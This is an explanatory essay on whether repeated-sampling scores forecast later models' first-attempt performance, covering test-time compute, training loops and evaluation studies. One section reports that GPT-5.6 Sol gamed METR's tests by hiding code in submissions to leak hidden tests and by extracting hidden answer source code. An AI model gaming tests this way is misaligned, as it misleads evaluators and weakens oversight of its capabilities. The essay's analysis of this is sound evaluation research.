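*AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 13.9 percent on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 70.0 percent with 256. Random guessing among the 1,000 possible answers would score only 23 percent in 256 attempts, so it can't explain the whole result. But a model that could solve 61 percent of the problems and guessed randomly on the rest would also score about 70 percent. Guesses are also rarely random, and a model that could narrow each answer down to 100 values would pass 92 percent of the problems in 256 attempts without solving any of them.

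Such successes are a poor guide to the next model, because there is no reason to expect it to be better at guessing. One remedy is to count only problems with a success rate above some threshold. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 1,024, the average threshold under these weights is 1 in 1,025, almost exactly the success rate of a blind guess on the AIME. A threshold of 5 percent would exclude blind guesses, but it would also exclude genuine rare successes such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's 3 in 100 in Heelan's test.

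A better remedy, where available, is a benchmark whose answers are too hard to guess. With ten billion equally likely answers, 10,000 blind guesses have a one in a million chance of including the right one. Long symbolic expressions are similarly hard to guess, but this doesn't help when the answer key is wrong, as it was for some FrontierMath problems. Formal proofs offer stronger protection because the checker examines every step, not just the result.

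### When the definition of success decides the result

A model can also pass a test by cheating, and evaluators then have to decide whether to count the pass. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this decision in June when it estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment instead of doing the task. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup.

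The same set of runs led to three very different estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

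Counting cheating as failure may understate what a model can do, because the model might also have been able to complete the task honestly. But if cheating counts as success, a model can score well by finding a leaked answer, without being skilled at the task. More attempts would inflate the score further if the checker couldn't detect cheating, since each attempt is another chance to find a loophole. A forecast based on those successes could fail as soon as developers fixed the tests.

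### Successes that developers can train on

When a program can recognise a correct answer, the user can submit it now and the developer can train the next model on it. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) notes that searching takes extra compute for every question, and instead fine-tunes the model on verified answers so that a single attempt succeeds more often. Any wrong answers the checker accepts also enter the training data. Stroebl and colleagues expect these false positives to limit how much weaker models can gain from training on their own accepted attempts.

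Successes that only an expert can pick out are harder to use in either way. In Heelan's test, a developer who did not know the flaw would have had no easy way to reward only o3's correct reports. Such successes may stay rare until somebody builds a better checker, but they can also become common as models improve generally, as Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos Preview's security skills. Before treating a pass@k score as a preview, a forecaster should find out what checked the attempts and whether a developer could run the same check on many thousands of training problems.

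## Thinking longer: how accuracy grows with test-time compute

A user who can't pick the right answer out of a hundred can use the same computation for one long attempt. The model writes out its reasoning, checks it, goes back when something looks wrong, and submits a single answer, so the result counts as pass@1. It is less clear whether a model that thinks for a long time can do what its successor will do in a short time.

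### One long chain or many short ones

Suppose a model can use 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It could make ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each. The attempts share only the prompt, so neither a mistake nor a useful idea in one carries over to the others. With enough hardware, all ten can run at once, and the user waits only as long as one attempt takes. The system then needs a way to choose among the ten answers.

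The model could instead write a single chain of 100,000 tokens, in which each step builds on everything before it. The steps run one after another, so the user waits about ten times as long. The chain also takes somewhat more computation than ten short attempts, because the model refers back to all the earlier text for each new token. But the model can reuse partial results and fix a mistake without starting again.

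Burnham's example of ten steps that each succeed 70 percent of the time illustrates how much such repairs can help. If the model notices every failed step and retries it once, each step succeeds 91 percent of the time, and the success rate of the whole solution rises from about 3 to 39 percent, with about three extra steps. Without repairs, it would take about 17 separate attempts, or 170 steps, to have a 39 percent chance that at least one succeeds. The benefit of a long chain therefore depends on how well the model judges its own work, since the success rate rises to just 11 percent if the model notices only half of its failed steps.

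A model that starts a long chain with the wrong idea may also use its whole budget on that idea, while a fresh attempt might start with a different one. Many systems therefore combine long chains with repeated sampling. For example, OpenAI raised its o1 model's score on the 2024 AIME from 74 percent with one long chain to 93 percent by generating 1,000 chains and ranking them with a learned scorer.

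### The o1 curves

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), which introduced o1, has two charts of the model's pass@1 on the AIME, one against the compute used in training and the other against the compute used in answering. Both use a logarithmic scale for compute, and accuracy rises roughly in a straight line on each. OpenAI credits reinforcement learning, which it says taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when the current one isn't working.

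Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that OpenAI's o1 training chart probably counts only reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with very incomplete pretraining to draw it. The chart therefore shows what happens when the same base model is trained further, and provides little evidence about a new generation with new pretraining.

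Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis means costs grow exponentially while accuracy grows only linearly. Suppose a model scores 20 percent when each answer costs $1, and every tenfold increase in cost adds 20 points. It would score 40 percent at $10 per answer, 60 percent at $100 and 80 percent at $1,000. The first 20-point gain adds $9 to the cost of each answer, and the last adds $900. The line must also flatten eventually, since no score can exceed 100 percent.

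By the same arithmetic, a successor that scored 20 points more at every price in this example would score as high for $1 as its predecessor did for $10. But o1's charts don't show how much test-time compute is equivalent to a given amount of training. Measuring that requires testing many models at different stages of training, each with many test-time budgets.

### Trading search for training in a board game

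*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) had already measured this for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of possible continuations, using the network to suggest moves and judge positions.

Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved about 2,800 snapshots during training. On the 9×9 board, he tested some of the snapshots with searches of 1 to 512 nodes, or positions in the search tree. A one-node search means playing without looking ahead, much like a language model answering without thinking.

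Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about 15 times less search, down to a minimum of one node. Ten times more search improved play as much as about seven times more training. This comes close to supporting the preview claim, because a lightly trained network with a large search plays as well as a better-trained network will with a small one.

Jones was surprised that training compute and compute used during play could so easily substitute for each other, because he had thought of compute during play as much less valuable. His explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play across all positions.

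The exchange had limits, though, because each snapshot's strength followed an S-shaped curve as its search grew, so beyond some point more search added little. At the measured rate, going from 1 node to 512 would improve play as much as about 200 times more training, but only for a snapshot whose curve kept rising over that whole range. Hex also has exact rules for legal moves and winning, whereas a language model writing an essay or a proof in ordinary prose has to rely on its own judgement.

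In a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern cited Jones's curves to warn that search raises a score immediately, but the gains soon level off and further improvement requires a better model to direct the search. He thought this evidence was more relevant than experiments with a single fixed language model, which tend to favor solutions that use little compute on easy problems.

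Estimates for language models suggest a somewhat worse trade-off between training and test-time compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that a developer who uses ten times less training compute needs about 25 times more test-time compute to make up for it. In every release period the analysis covered, performance levelled off once models used enough tokens. The trade-off also depended on the task, with larger models gaining more from each token on long, hard tasks and smaller models gaining more on easy ones.

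### When a small model matched a larger one

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of using the same amount of computation to solve 500 problems from the MATH benchmark with Google's PaLM 2-S*. They first sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and divided the problems into five groups by the model's success rate, so a "hard" problem was one that this particular model rarely solved.

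One method was to fine-tune the model on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one, so that it learned to revise its answers. The model's success rate kept rising over many revisions, even though it had seen at most four wrong answers in a row during training. But it also turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so a verifier or a vote still had to choose among the answers in the sequence.

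Revising slightly outperformed making separate attempts when both produced the same number of answers. Revision alone worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Snell and colleagues suggest that the model's first answer to an easy problem is usually on the right track, whereas a hard problem may need a completely different approach.

They also tried beam search, in which the system writes several possible first steps, keeps those that a verifier scores highest, continues each one in several ways and repeats. Beam search beat best-of-n on small budgets but often did worse on large ones. On easy problems, larger searches reduced accuracy, apparently because they found wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly scored highly. Beam search helped on moderately hard problems, but no method made much progress on the hardest fifth.

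Choosing the best method for each difficulty group saved up to three quarters of the computation. With revisions, for example, 64 answers could do better than best-of-n with 256. The savings figure leaves out the 2,048 samples that Snell and colleagues used to measure difficulty, so the real saving would be smaller unless difficulty could be estimated with little computation.

They did guard against another source of inflated scores by choosing methods on one half of the problems and testing them on the other. By contrast, *SETS* (2025), which has a model check and correct its own answers, plots the best score among all settings at each level of compute, so some settings may look best partly by luck. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and likewise found that no method was best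 in every case.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each problem once. For a fair comparison, they let the small model spend everything it saved by being small. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and answering takes about two. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, and R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in pretraining, the small model can spend

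M + 3(M − 1)/R

times as much computation on each answer for the same total cost. With M = 14, that is about 258 times as much when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. A model that answers few questions can therefore think about each one for much longer, because most of the saving comes from cheaper training.

The small model with extra compute often did better than the large one on easy and medium problems, especially when R was low. The large model usually did better on the hardest problems or when R was high. The comparison favoured the small model in one respect, since it had extra training to revise its answers or a trained verifier to guide it, while the large model gave only a single answer.

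This supports a limited version of the preview claim. Where extra compute can replace a larger or better-trained model, the current model's results with a lot of test-time compute preview what that model will do with little. But the preview can be too high on easy problems and too low on hard ones. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) gives an extreme example of a preview that is too high. With a well-chosen strategy, a model with 1 billion parameters outscored one with 405 billion on a set of MATH problems, so its score would have overestimated the larger model's.

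### Larger budgets in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how newer models use far larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reported tests of hacking skills, run with the security firm Irregular, in which models could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

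Recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed, while older models gained less. The average run cost only about $10 at the 50-million-token limit, but running many tasks several times each was expensive.

AISI's companion study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared the effects of larger token budgets and newer models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. Raising the budget from 10 to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Even a 59 percent improvement would have taken GPT-4o to only 2.7 steps, so giving it ten times more compute would have shown almost nothing about what models could do eighteen months later.

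McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended AISI's tests to seven benchmarks. They gave models much larger budgets than usual and let them submit more than one answer. When a run became too long, the software replaced its earlier parts with a summary written by the model. The benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied widely:

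| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
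| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two programming benchmarks are small partly because their usual budgets were already large. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it comes from only twelve problems.

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that shared the same total budget, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The ten runs solved 60.6 percent of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 41.7 percent for the single run. On SWE-Bench Pro, they solved 70.1 percent, compared with 67.3 percent, but they solved more than the single run only once the total budget reached 23 to 30 million tokens. Tasks that involve working in a software environment seem to need a long run before starting over helps.

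Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget across several short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A pass@10 score from short attempts may therefore understate what these models can do in one long attempt, let alone what their successors will do.

### Where longer runs stop helping

A larger token budget doesn't help a model that keeps repeating the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. When models received no feedback, this rule ended more than 90 percent of runs on four of the five benchmarks tested. Most of these runs ended well below the token limit.

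Telling models whether each answer was right kept them searching for longer. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. But a long run with such feedback resembles pass@k more than pass@1, since the model can keep guessing until an answer is marked correct. Even without feedback, the main results counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

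Long runs can also waste money. AISI calculated the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grew, the cost per success fell at first, because more attempts had time to finish, and then rose. AISI had expected the rise, since the extra tokens increasingly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or can't solve the task at all.

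A curve can level off because the task is too hard for the model or because the model has little of the task left to complete. On AISI's 32-step network, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off apparently because the task was beyond it, while a recent version of Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. An earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

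McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks. The newer models also solved more tasks on all six, and on three of them the improvement was concentrated on the hardest tasks. These results suggest that a better model is not just equivalent to more compute, since it would then mostly solve the same tasks with fewer tokens. However, an older model might still have solved some of these tasks with an even larger budget. This is plausible on TerminalBench, where every model was still improving at the budget limit, but less likely on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models had levelled off before reaching it.

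### A preview about a year ahead

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for hacking tasks, like METR's but at 80 percent success instead of 50. For the best current models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had found that the horizon at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so models a year from now would need only 2.5 million tokens to roughly match what today's best models do with 50 million.

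The estimate is fragile, partly because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. It may also be impossible for later models to match the preview within 2.5 million tokens. AISI found that the longer a task took people, the more tokens even the shortest successful run used, which suggests that long tasks require a minimum amount of work. No model completed the 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. Unless later models learn to use far fewer tokens, they may still need tens of millions for a 14-hour task. They would then improve by completing it more reliably in one long attempt, and a test limited to 2.5 million tokens would not detect that.

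## How training turns occasional success into first-attempt success

Developers can repeatedly train a model on its own successful attempts. The model makes many attempts at a set of problems, a checker marks them, the developer trains the model to make the successful attempts more likely, and the improved model starts again. This loop is the main reason to expect the next model to routinely solve problems that the current model rarely solves.

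### Sampling, checking and training

Researchers used the loop on games before they used it on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called it *expert iteration*. The "expert" is a tree search guided by a neural network, and the "apprentice" is the network alone, which learns to choose the search's moves without searching. In each round, the strength of the search limits how strong the network can become, and how close the network gets to that limit depends on how well it learns to imitate the search. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which raises the limit for the next round.

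Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a similar loop in *STaR* to improve reasoning in GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each training question, and the researchers kept only the reasoning that ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned the original model on that reasoning, used the fine-tuned model to generate the next batch, and repeated this until the score stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6 to 68.8 percent.

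The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new training problems, because failed attempts gave it nothing to learn from. To fix this, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer, asked it for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as if there had been no hint. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA reached 72.5 percent.

They also tested the loop on addition, where GPT-J at first got fewer than 1 percent of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. With hints, it learned sums of several lengths at once. Without them, it usually did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Sampling the original model on longer sums would have produced almost no correct answers, although the loop could teach it those sums after it learned shorter ones. Repeated sampling can therefore underestimate what the next model can do when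 hard problems build on easier ones. But the loop needs some initial successes, and it didn't work with the weaker GPT-2 even on arithmetic.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, ran the loop on Google's larger PaLM 2 models. In each round they drew 32 attempts per MATH problem and kept at most 10 correct solutions to each, so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. After three rounds, the largest model's pass@1 on test problems was 41.9 percent, compared with 40.3 percent after a single round with three times as many attempts. The difference is small but in the expected direction, since later rounds sample from a better model.

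### Learning to do best-of-n in one attempt

If a model learned to imitate the old model's best-of-n sampling with a perfect checker, its success rate in one attempt on the training problems would equal the old model's pass@n.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, trained models towards this goal, though with a learned reward model instead of a perfect checker. They used the fact that if a model's single attempt already matches the original model's best of n, the best of n attempts from the new model matches the best of n² from the original. Ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 would therefore make one attempt as good as the original model's best of 1,024, though real training falls somewhat short in each round.

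Researchers measure how far selection or training has moved a model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer, they take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average this over the answers the new model gives. The usual figure for best-of-n is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

whose square root is the d in Gao and colleagues' formula for reward models. It comes from ranking answers by score. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. In a single random attempt, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n·u^(n − 1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1)·log u, and the average of log u over the chosen answers is −1/n, which gives the formula. The distance is 3.6 for 100 attempts and 8.2 for 10,000.

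The formula is exact only if no two attempts tie and each answer has a negligible probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is otherwise an upper bound, and that it stays close to the true distance when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n attempts. Their counterexample is a model that gives a right and a wrong answer equally often. Selection can at most double the probability of the right answer, so the distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

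Right-or-wrong marking has the same effect because all correct attempts tie, so once one attempt is right, further attempts change nothing. If the success rate is p and the system picks at random among correct attempts, the distance cannot exceed log(1/p). At p = 0.01, this limit is 4.6, just over half the value the formula gives for 10,000 attempts.

Reinforcement learning resembles best-of-n because developers usually combine the reward with a penalty on this same distance, to keep the model close to where it started. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is the exact solution to this combined objective when the reward depends on an answer's rank in a particular way and the penalty has strength 1/(n − 1), so a weaker penalty corresponds to a larger n. Both methods start from answers the model already gives and change how often they appear. Best-of-n discards low-scoring answers after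 the model has written them, while reinforcement learning changes the model so that it writes fewer of them.

### What ideal training does to a success rate

The penalised problem has a simple solution, which Beirami and colleagues give in general form: multiply the old probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the probability of every right answer is multiplied by w = exp(1/β), and the wrong answers keep their old weight. The right answers then have a total weight of wp and the wrong ones 1 − p, so

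new p = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

Here w is the factor by which training multiplies the odds of a right answer, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The table shows the trained model's chance of success in one attempt when w = 1,000, next to the old model's chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts.

| Old success rate | New success rate in one attempt | Old chance of success in 1,000 attempts |
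|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | almost 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | almost 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of problems at the first four rates, pass@1 after training would be 62 percent, close to the 68 percent pass@1,000 before training. The strongest theoretical argument for treating pass@k as a preview of the next model's pass@1 is that ideal training and repeated sampling both multiply very small success rates by about 1,000. With either one, problems go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved at an original success rate of around 1 in 1,000.

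But the formula doesn't determine how large w will be in a real training run, so a forecaster still has to choose k. The results of Singh and colleagues suggest a small value. Their largest gains were on questions that the base model had answered correctly 25 to 75 percent of the time, with smaller gains on those below 25 percent. The formula gives this pattern when w is small. With w = 2, a problem that the base model solves 50 percent of the time gains 17 percentage points, while one it solves 1 percent of the time gains only 1.

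The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Learning to solve one problem can make another harder or, as happened with addition, easier.

Another difficulty is that the reward in this kind of training depends only on the final answer, so a right answer reached by faulty reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling with more randomness to find more right answers, but more of those answers came with bad reasoning, and training on them made the model worse.

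### When every attempt in a group fails

The formula raises any nonzero success rate, but a real training run can only reward successes it has sampled. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has this limit. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely.

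When one attempt in a group of 8 succeeds, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group provides no signal towards the right answer. A group in which every attempt succeeds has no effect either, but the model needs no more training on that problem.

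The chance that a group of 8 contains at least one success is the model's pass@8 on that problem, which is 7.7 percent at p = 0.01 and 0.8 percent at p = 0.001. At the lower rate, training would need about 125 groups on average to find a single success. Larger groups help, but they cost more for every problem in the training set:

| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Group of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
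| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 9.7% |

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that updates from other problems keep changing the shared weights and may make a rare right answer even rarer before any group includes it. The ideal formula can't produce this loss, so Zhou attributes it to training on small groups.

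The effect of an occasional success depends on the training method. The simplest form of reinforcement learning maximises the average of p, the success rate on each problem, so raising one problem's rate from 1 to 2 percent counts the same as raising another's from 50 to 51. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that other methods maximise different functions of p. GRPO comes close to maximising the arcsine of √p, and training only on the successes comes close to maximising log p. A small improvement at 1 percent counts about 5 times as much as the same improvement at 50 percent under GRPO, and about 50 times as much when training only on successes.

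Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out what GRPO would do with exact averages instead of small groups. The success rate follows the formula above, except that w depends on the current success rate and changes from round to round. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero,

w = exp(1 / (β·√(p(1 − p)))).

With β = 1, w is about 7 for a problem the model solves 50 percent of the time and about 23,000 for one it solves 1 percent of the time. Ideal GRPO therefore favours rare successes much more strongly than common ones. Mroueh proves that the success rate settles above its starting point unless it starts at zero.

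*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects training directly to pass@k. The logarithm of a success rate can be written as

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

where each (1 − p)^k equals 1 minus pass@k. Maximising log p therefore means improving pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on together, with less weight on each successive term. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first. The paper proposes averaging the update over the successful attempts instead of over all attempts, which brings in terms up to roughly the size of the group. A developer who samples more attempts per problem then also gives rare successes more weight. But if no attempt in the group succeeds, this method gets no signal either.

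### Gwern's argument and a reply

In January 2025, soon after OpenAI announced o3, Gwern argued in a comment on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* that models like o1 are valuable mainly as a source of training data. He was guessing at OpenAI's methods from outside, and said that each problem o1 solves can become a training example for o3. If o1 reaches the right answer after many false starts, the developer can cut the dead ends and train the next model on the clean solution. That model should then reach the answer more directly and can use its own test-time compute on harder problems.

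If he was right, the loop could also link models with different pretraining, because a developer can train any new model on an old one's solutions. Singh and colleagues found that the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more when trained on the larger PaLM 2-L's solutions than on its own. But they trained a weaker model on a stronger one's solutions, and a successor is usually stronger than its predecessor. Gwern also thought that developers might keep the most expensive models private and release only cheaper ones trained on their output. Two consecutive public models could then be several rounds of training apart, which would make it harder to choose k from past releases.

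Another commenter asked where the feedback would come from outside games, simple programs and formal proofs, since it isn't clear how to check a summary of a book or a proof written in English. Without a reliable check, they saw no guarantee that a later model's answer after long thought would be better than its first guess. Someone suggested scoring a summary by how well a model could reconstruct the book from it, but a summary could score well on that test and still be poor for a human reader.

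Gwern largely shared the doubt. He did not expect coding skill to make a model brilliant at booking plane tickets, and he noted that a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. His argument is therefore strongest in mathematics and programming. In other fields, it depends on whether skills learned in those two carry over, or whether developers find better ways to check answers.

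### From training problems to new problems

The formulas above describe problems that the model trains on, but a benchmark is supposed to consist of problems that it has never trained on. A benchmark preview comes true only if the developer has other problems on which the model sometimes succeeds, training makes those successes more common, and the improvement carries over to the benchmark. Discussions of the preview claim often skip the last condition. In the extreme case, a model could memorise the answer to every training problem and be no better at anything else.

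In Singh and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with every round, but accuracy on new MATH problems improved only a little after the first round, and accuracy on new programming problems fell in the second. They suspect that the model was overfitting, meaning that it learned details of the training problems that didn't help with new ones. Programming may have done worse because it had only 2,342 training problems, compared with 7,500 for MATH.

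Some of the improvement carried over to problems outside the training set. Training on MATH also raised scores on the easier word problems of GSM8K, and 1,000 MATH problems were enough for a significant gain on the test set. Zelikman and colleagues' model solved many nine- and ten-digit sums after training only on shorter ones. Carrying over is easier with addition, though, because the same procedure works for every sum, whereas a competition problem may require an idea absent from the training set.

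The results on MATH also show roughly how far off a forecast based on repeated sampling can be. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct model-written solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 training problems, or two thirds. A forecaster who used that share to predict the trained model's pass@1 on test problems would have been about 25 points too high. The comparison is loose because the training and test problems differ, but Singh and colleagues warn that their method may not raise pass@1 to the earlier pass@k when k is large.

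If benchmark problems leak into the training set, the error can go the other way. The loop then trains the model on the benchmark itself, and the model's first-attempt score there may reach the level that repeated sampling predicted, even if the model has not improved on any other problem.

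## Controlled tests: does pass@k before training predict pass@1 after it?

Suppose a developer has several versions of a model and can put only one of them through reinforcement learning. If the reweighting theory is right, the best choice is probably the version with the highest pass@k, because training can reward only the successes a model already produces. Researchers can test this by training all the versions in the same way and checking whether pass@k or pass@1 before training better predicted the final pass@1. Pass@k is worth the extra sampling only if it predicts better.

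### Choosing which version to train

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and using more than a million hours of processor time. They first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked solutions to mathematics problems. One set of experiments varied the number of solutions and how often they were repeated. The other varied the choice of solutions, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. They then trained every version with the same GRPO reinforcement learning, in runs of up to five days. They measured pass@1 and pass@64 before reinforcement learning and pass@1 after it, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

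A high pass@1 after fine-tuning was often a poor guide to performance after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on short solutions raised pass@1 quickly, but the resulting models gained less from reinforcement learning. Repeating solutions in the training data had a similar effect. In one comparison, Llama models trained on varied solutions without repetition started reinforcement learning 5 percent behind those trained on repeated solutions and finished about 6 percent ahead.

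Kang and colleagues judged each predictor by Spearman's rank correlation and by R². The rank correlation is 1 if the predictor puts the models in exactly the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the right one. For R², they fitted a straight line to some of the models and used it to predict the final scores of the others. An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than always guessing the average. The table gives R² for lines fitted to about half of the models.

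| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Versions | Rank correlation: pass@1 | Rank correlation: pass@64 | R²: pass@1 | R²: pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition | Llama | 16 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Amount and repetition | Mistral | 10 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama | 17 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Mistral | 12 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

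Pass@64 was the better predictor in every row, but each row alone is weak evidence because it covers few models. With ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 0.3 to 0.95 for a rank correlation of 0.78 and roughly 0.7 to 0.98 for one of 0.92.

Pass@64 had its weakest result on Mistral, with an R² of 0.57 that varied widely with the choice of models used to fit the line. The model's loss on worked solutions held back from fine-tuning, which rises when the model overfits, did better there, with an R² of 0.79. But this loss isn't a fair way to compare models fine-tuned on different kinds of solutions, because some kinds are easier to predict than others.

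More fine-tuning might improve a model on every measure, which would make the models easy to rank. For the Llama versions trained on different solutions, Kang and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation separately for small, medium and large amounts of fine-tuning. Pass@64 had correlations of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.94, compared with 0.77, 0.60 and 0.70 for pass@1.

These figures exclude a third model, Qwen3-4B. Kang and colleagues left it out because its versions reached similar scores after reinforcement learning, regardless of how they had been fine-tuned. Yet in their appendix they describe some of those versions as visibly better after the full training and others as significantly worse. The correlations therefore omit a model for which fine-tuning scores predicted the final results particularly poorly.

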